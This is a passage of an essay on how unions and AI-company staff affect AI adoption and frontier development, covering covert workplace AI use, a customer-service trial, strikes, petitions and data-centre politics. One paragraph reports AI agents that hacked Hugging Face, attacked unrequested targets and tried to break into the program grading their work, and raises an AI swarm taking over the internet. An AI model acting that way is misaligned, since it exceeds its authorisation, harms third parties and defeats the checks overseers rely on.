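A larger survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. University of Melbourne researchers carried it out independently, with some funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, including by uploading sensitive company information to public tools. Two-thirds had used AI output without evaluating it, 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI, and more than half had avoided revealing that they had used it.

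Those answers may understate the problem, because people tend to under-report their own rule-breaking. The question about policies covers both minor and serious breaches, so the answers to it are a poor guide to how much harm results.

Workers' secret use of AI defeats most of the protections that unions bargain for. A notice clause does nothing, because management can't give notice of a system it doesn't know about. An editor who thinks a reporter wrote a paragraph won't check it for the kinds of errors chatbots make. When a mistake does surface, nobody can trace it to the tool, so neither the employer nor the union learns how often the tool fails.

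A ban can also do the most harm to the people who would gain the most from AI. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals. Eight of them worked at companies that prohibited generative AI, and some of the eight admitted using it secretly. One explained that finding a colleague's chat message during a meeting meant pressing a string of keys while everyone waited. Another participant, who occasionally had colleagues reporting to them, had ignored secret use when the work seemed responsible and the AI seemed to have improved it.

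Most unapproved AI use probably has nothing to do with unions, since it is common in countries and industries where nobody has blocked AI. Blocking a tool is likely to lead to unapproved use only when workers can get a similar tool on their own. A reporter whose newsroom refuses an AI translator can paste the story into a free chatbot, but a nurse can't install a sepsis alert. The German survey shows the same limit. About half of the people whose main AI tool came from their employer used AI for diagnosis or analysis, compared with about 30% of those who had found their own.

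An approved tool that the union helped test may therefore be safer than no tool, if workers would otherwise use a chatbot in secret. Arntz and colleagues found that people whose employer had introduced their main tool were about 8 percentage points more likely to have had training. But the difference disappeared among colleagues at the same workplace, which suggests that some employers train everyone more and that approving a tool doesn't by itself lead to training.

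### When standards spread instead

Resistance in one workplace can also reduce harmful adoption elsewhere. In pattern bargaining, a union settles with one employer and then asks others in the industry for the same terms. The spread of AI clauses through the NewsGuild's contracts looks like an example, although the clauses could also have spread because journalists across the industry had the same worries at the same time.

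Unions can affect the terms of workers who don't belong to one. Agnolin and colleagues describe governments extending union agreements to non-members and employers raising pay to discourage staff from unionising. Maksimovic and Yang measured how far higher pay spreads within a firm. Compared with plants of entirely non-union firms, unionised plants paid 13% more. Non-union plants with the same owner as a unionised plant paid 8.1% more if they were in the same industry and 4.5% more if they were not.

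Union terms on AI may not spread to non-union workplaces as readily as union pay does. McClatchy's non-union papers, for example, have not gained the byline protection that the Sacramento Bee's journalists won. An employer who wants to keep a union out has more reason to copy a raise, which staff notice every month, than a rule about testing software.

Legislation can extend a term won in a union contract to workers outside the union. The 2023 agreement between Hollywood's performers and studios required studios to give a performer a reasonably specific description of how they would use a digital replica before the performer consented to it. In 2024 California passed AB 2602, which the performers' union backed. Under this law, a contract term that lets a company use a replica in place of the performer's own work is unenforceable without such a description, unless a lawyer or a union represented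 the performer. The law therefore mainly helps performers outside the union. It protects their livelihoods more than public safety, but a rule on testing or human review could spread in the same way.

Whether it helps for resistance to spread to other workplaces depends on how good the rule is for choosing which systems to block. In the earlier invented example, selective resistance was worth +24. If every two systems it blocked led another workplace to block one more of the same kind, it would be worth +36. With the same rate of spread, resistance that blocked 30% of all systems would go from −6 to −9.

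### How much leakage it takes

Leakage usually weakens resistance, and reverses its effect only if the blocked systems do enough extra harm in the new place. In the selective case, if a tenth of the blocked systems move elsewhere, they must do seven times as much harm there before resistance stops being worthwhile. If a quarter move, they must do three times as much, and if three-quarters move, about 1.2 times as much.

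When hospital staff resist an AI alert on a ward, little of its use is likely to move elsewhere, so resistance should keep most of its effect. A robot that moves to another factory with similar safety rules does about the same harm there, so the move makes resistance less effective but not harmful. The most worrying case is writing, translation and similar work on a laptop. Staff can replace a blocked tool in minutes, and the replacement may be untested for the job and unknown to any reviewer. If a newsroom refuses a tool whose output an editor must check, and staff secretly use chatbots instead, it could publish more errors.

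### What delay costs customers and workers

The harm from keeping a useful system out ranges from lost seconds to lost lives. Driverless cars and hospital warning systems such as CONCERN are at the upper end. Customer service, where researchers have run some of the best field studies of AI at work, is nearer the lower end.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave an AI assistant to a random half of 5,940 customer service agents, all with less than a year in the job. When a customer asked about something like a refund or a late delivery, the assistant suggested what the problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

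| Outcome | Normal level | Effect of access to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | 7.9% shorter |
| Length of the whole chat | 466 seconds | 1.1% shorter |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | 3.46 | 0.04 higher |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 35% | 1.2 points lower |
| Customers back with the same problem within three days | 38% | No detectable change |

Access therefore saved about five seconds per chat. These averages include agents who rarely or never used the assistant, and agents overall used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant had roughly four times the effect of having access to it, shortening chats by 4.1% and raising ratings by 0.18 points. Even when agents used it, customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem.

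The effect also varied between agents. Agents with the lowest earlier ratings improved most. The top fifth got lower ratings when they used the assistant, and more of their customers came back. Agents often handled two or three chats at once, and the best ones spent longer away from each customer when they used the AI, which may have interrupted a routine that already worked.

Other studies of customer service find larger gains in speed. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025) followed 5,172 support agents as a company introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality. Ni and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Zhang and Narayandas, in which AI suggestions sped up replies in online chats and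 improved customers' mood.

If a union blocked such a tool, newer and weaker staff and their customers would lose the most. The best agents would lose little, and might do better work without it. A union could therefore misjudge the tool if its most experienced members speak for everyone. They could truthfully report that the assistant made their own service worse, but a ban based on that report would still harm most customers. Compulsory use would instead harm the best agents' customers. Letting each agent choose, as Alibaba did, works better than a ban or compulsion, since agents with lower earlier ratings used the assistant more. It isn't a complete solution, because the best agents who did use it served their customers worse.

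Improving a task doesn't automatically benefit the firm. Saving five seconds on a chat benefits Alibaba only if agents handle more customers or the company needs fewer agents. Arntz and colleagues point out that AI had not yet produced measurable gains in overall productivity, despite clear improvements in experiments. They suggest that many people use it only occasionally, without training or any change in how they organise their work. Delaying a tool that workplaces haven't adapted to may therefore cost less than the experiments imply. But current models are far more capable than those in Alibaba's trial, so the same delay would probably cost more now.

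The trial delayed adoption very little, because Alibaba made the assistant available to every agent the day after the four weeks ended. A union that demanded a four-week trial, with results broken down by experience, would have postponed the benefits by a month, and the results could have shown the company which staff not to push into using the assistant.

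## Can organised workers slow the development of the most powerful AI?

Nurses can sometimes get a bad sepsis alert removed from their own ward, which stops it from doing harm there. But the most powerful models can become dangerous before any customer has access, while a company is still training them or its own researchers are using them. Only a few companies develop these models. Unions of nurses, writers or drivers don't represent those companies' employees, and they can't file a grievance about a training run.

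In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The attack would still have happened if every unionised hospital and newsroom had refused to use OpenAI's products.

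Workers could still slow development in other ways. The staff of AI companies could refuse to do the work, electricians could refuse to wire data centres, and workers elsewhere could cut the companies' sales. In each case, though, a delay at one company may barely delay the technology.

### How much delay one company's pause buys

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in full in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay. He called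 six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, added the pause to their model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The forecasters also modelled waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help build the next one.

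| Slowdown | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining, while other research continues | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

These figures are medians of very wide ranges. The pause causes so little delay mainly because research continues. Staff can keep running smaller experiments and use what they learn in the postponed training run, so the model starts late but should be better. A waiting period causes more delay because it applies to every new model. Even then, researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) give this reason for their own result in *A 60-day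 waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Their result is for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

A strike might achieve more than Anthropic's pause, because it would stop the experiments too. But the company's rivals would still limit the delay. If a company in the lead stops all work, the first dangerous model is delayed by the length of the stoppage or the length of the lead over the nearest rival, whichever is shorter. With a ten-week lead, a six-week strike delays the model by six weeks. With a three-week lead, the same strike delays it by only three weeks, because the rival gets there first. If the company was already behind, the strike causes no delay.

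By Amodei's estimate of the gaps between developers, a strike at one American company could delay the most powerful AI by a few months at most, however long it lasted. A stoppage at all the American companies could delay it by 6 to 12 months before Chinese developers caught up. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably require an agreement with China.

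A long strike at a careful company could also make things worse. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, supposes that the chance of a good outcome is about 80% if a careful company quickly builds the most powerful AI and 60% if a rival does. A careful company that stopped for good would then cut the chance by 20 points, unless its example led others to stop. If a coordinated slowdown raised the chance to 95% (an invented figure), stopping would be worthwhile only if it had a better than 57% chance of causing one. A strike shorter than the company's lead avoids this risk, because the careful company would still build the AI first.

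### Protests inside AI companies

The best-known staff protest at an AI company took place at Google in 2018. Google was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

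The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data-analysis company Palantir. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. By then it had become less tolerant of protest, firing about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The Maven protest changed Google's conduct for several years, but it didn't keep the technology from the military. The protesters' demand was also easier to meet than a demand for a slowdown would be, because Maven was a small contract and building stronger models is an AI company's main business.

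Staff at OpenAI showed much greater power in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman, who was back within five days. Many of them had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that the dismissal put in doubt. A threat from nearly the whole staff can evidently reverse a decision at an AI company within a week. But the staff used theirs to overrule the board, the only people with the formal power to slow the company down, and employees who own shares have a financial reason to do the same again.

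Attempts to unionise have been smaller. The Alphabet Workers Union formed in 2021 as a minority union without the right to bargain for Google's staff. The Financial Times reported that in 2025 about 300 people at the London office of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, sought to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had dropped its weapons pledge. Contract workers who rate answers from Google's Gemini models also organised that year over pay and conditions, and Wired reported that the contracting firm had laid off more than 200 of them.

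Even a recognised union would find it hard to bargain over how fast a company trains its models. American employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions. But courts mostly let management make decisions at the core of the business, such as what to produce, and a union can't lawfully hold up a contract to win a say in them. Benton (2026) points out in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that companies agreeing to slow down together would risk breaking antitrust law. Antitrust law largely exempts strikes, so a union with members at several developers could in principle coordinate a stoppage that their managers could not. The exemption is much less secure once a union and employers agree to restrict what the employers sell.

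### A petition that the bosses signed

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the companies that build the most advanced models signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back work with other countries on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask their employers to stop anything, and wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In a comment beside the signatures, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race that no actor is willing to leave unilaterally.

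The petition was hardly worker resistance in the usual sense, since Amodei signed it too, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Two months later, Amodei used the petition's phrase in his essay and proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators.

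It isn't possible to tell how much the petition contributed. The essay gives two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to build its successors, and neither is pressure from staff. Still, the evaluators could help employees when only a handful of people know about a dangerous test result, because an outsider who has seen it can report it with less to lose than an employee.

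### Should safety-minded staff leave or stay?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. Coxon wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate under such pressure, but did not call it fake. Coxon also argued that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

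Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He stayed at the company. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

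Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, then urged others to follow. In an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he grants that staff have real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He wants people to join groups like LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that stays under human control, which has commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

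Many employees answer that less careful people would take their places if they left. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, says former colleagues feel trapped between that outcome and taking part in enormous harm. Alexander (2026) gives a fuller reply in *Against SURA*. SURA is his name for the view that people, companies and countries should stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Alexander would prefer a global pause, but if nobody can arrange one, he wants careful companies to keep their lead until the last moment, then use all of it for alignment research with the help of very advanced models. That plan requires good alignment teams inside the leading companies, and resignations would weaken them.

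The objection is stronger for alignment researchers than for pretraining researchers. If an alignment researcher leaves and the company hires someone less careful, its models may become less safe. When a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves, the company loses some of the labour that makes its models more powerful, and the fallback plan is weakened much less. Bengio's advice therefore seems better suited to staff who build capabilities, though his letter addresses anyone who puts safety first.

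Workers who stay at a company can also have an effect. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short in the company's own alignment tests. That required people to run the tests and decision-makers to believe the results. But OpenAI had already trained the model, so the decision held back only its release.

Some people would stay at an AI company to raise the alarm if it were about to lose control of a system. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is sceptical of this plan. Companies are likely to restrict key information to senior staff, and to do so more tightly as the stakes rise. A whistleblower would also get only one chance and would need clear evidence.

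Researchers with scarce skills can also exert pressure when they choose an employer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls telling recruits who had joined because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they had turned down. He says that once a few had done this, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This is an employer's flattering account of its own influence, but the mechanism is plausible. It works only while careful researchers are looking for jobs at AI companies.

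All of this influence may be temporary. New York's typographers lost theirs when the newspapers learned to publish without them, and AI companies are trying to automate their own research. Amodei says AI's growing ability to build the next generation of models has been the main reason for faster progress since about the summer of 2026. As models do more of the work, a walkout disrupts the company less. Staff who intend to use their collective power to slow development would have more effect if they acted soon.

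### Who builds the data centres

Training the most powerful AI requires enormous data centres, and the people who build and wire them often belong to unions. If these workers refused the work, they would affect construction more directly than a petition would. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data-centre construction until the country has federal safeguards on AI. Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (2026) describes the positions unions took.

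National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants support the bill. Jamie Brown, a co-president of the nurses' union, called the unchecked growth of data centres a crisis for public health, the environment and workers' rights. Residents near the sites complain about water use, electricity bills, noise and air pollution.

The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) asks its members to lobby against any ban, arguing that bans would eliminate well-paid union jobs. Its president, Kenneth Cooper, wrote in 2025 that AI and the shift to clean energy had created a "historic opportunity" for the union to grow (Mills Rodrigo, 2025, *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI*). The building trades agree. Sean McGarvey, who leads their federation, attended the June groundbreaking for a 1.4-gigawatt data centre in Michigan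 for Oracle and OpenAI, and spoke of America's ability to lead in innovation. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, whose member unions are on both sides, says that AI needs guardrails but that a moratorium isn't the way to get them.

Faiz Shakir, Sanders's chief political adviser, replies that a data centre gives builders work for a short time, while the AI inside it may destroy many long-term jobs. Even if so, the electricians get the construction work and other people would lose the long-term jobs. The workers with the most direct control over the supply of computing power therefore have the strongest reason not to use that control. They would also need the cooperation of non-union builders, who make up most of the American construction workforce.

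Unlike a strike at a single company, a moratorium would apply to every developer that builds data centres in the United States. But it would work slowly, since existing data centres would keep running and companies could build abroad. A shortage of computing power wouldn't necessarily reduce training either, because a company short of chips could serve fewer customers and keep its training runs going. The moratorium's value for safety would also depend on which federal safeguards were required to end it. Rules on water and electricity would satisfy many of the bill's supporters without restricting the most powerful models.

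### Would fewer customers slow training?

AI companies pay for training partly from sales, so workers who keep AI out of their workplaces might slow the next model. Unions represent 11.2% of American wage and salary workers. If they blocked 30% of AI spending in the workplaces they cover, and those workplaces spent as much per worker as others, sales to American employers would be roughly 3.4% lower. A company whose revenue triples every year would make up that shortfall in about 11 days, and one whose revenue doubles would take about 18 days.

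The true effect is probably smaller. Finance and professional services, which are likely to be heavy users of AI, have almost no union members. AI companies also sell to consumers and to customers abroad, and investors fund model training long before sales cover its cost. Lower sales also wouldn't stop a company from using its best models in its own research, where Amodei sees progress accelerating. The calculation could be too low if a few prominent refusals frightened investors, but investors would have to expect many more refusals to follow.

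Some unions are helping AI companies find users. The American Federation of Teachers, with 1.8 million members, is setting up a National Academy for AI Instruction in New York with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy gives teachers free training. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, argues that AI is here to stay and that teachers should decide how schools use it. Roy Bahat, the venture capitalist who first proposed the academy, wrote that if it works for teachers, it might show how to train people in other occupations.

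Lois Weiner, a writer and activist in teachers' unions, told Truthout that leaders had made these decisions without an informed debate among members. The training could still make ordinary classroom use safer if teachers learn to spot a chatbot's mistakes, but it does not slow the companies that pay for it.

### Lobbying over the laws on AI developers

Unions can reach AI developers more directly through legislation. In 2025 several unions, including the Teamsters, lobbied against a federal proposal to bar states from enforcing their own AI rules. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. In June 2026 unions attacked a draft of the Great American AI Act because it would override state laws on the development of AI models, according to NOTUS's *Labor Unions Can't Keep Up With AI*. The AFL-CIO now sees its best prospects in the states.

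Unions have their own reasons to defend state laws, which include rules on automated management and driverless lorries. Their defence also helps protect California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, so unions can help make it safer for the few people who know about a dangerous model to speak up, even if the unions know nothing about it themselves.
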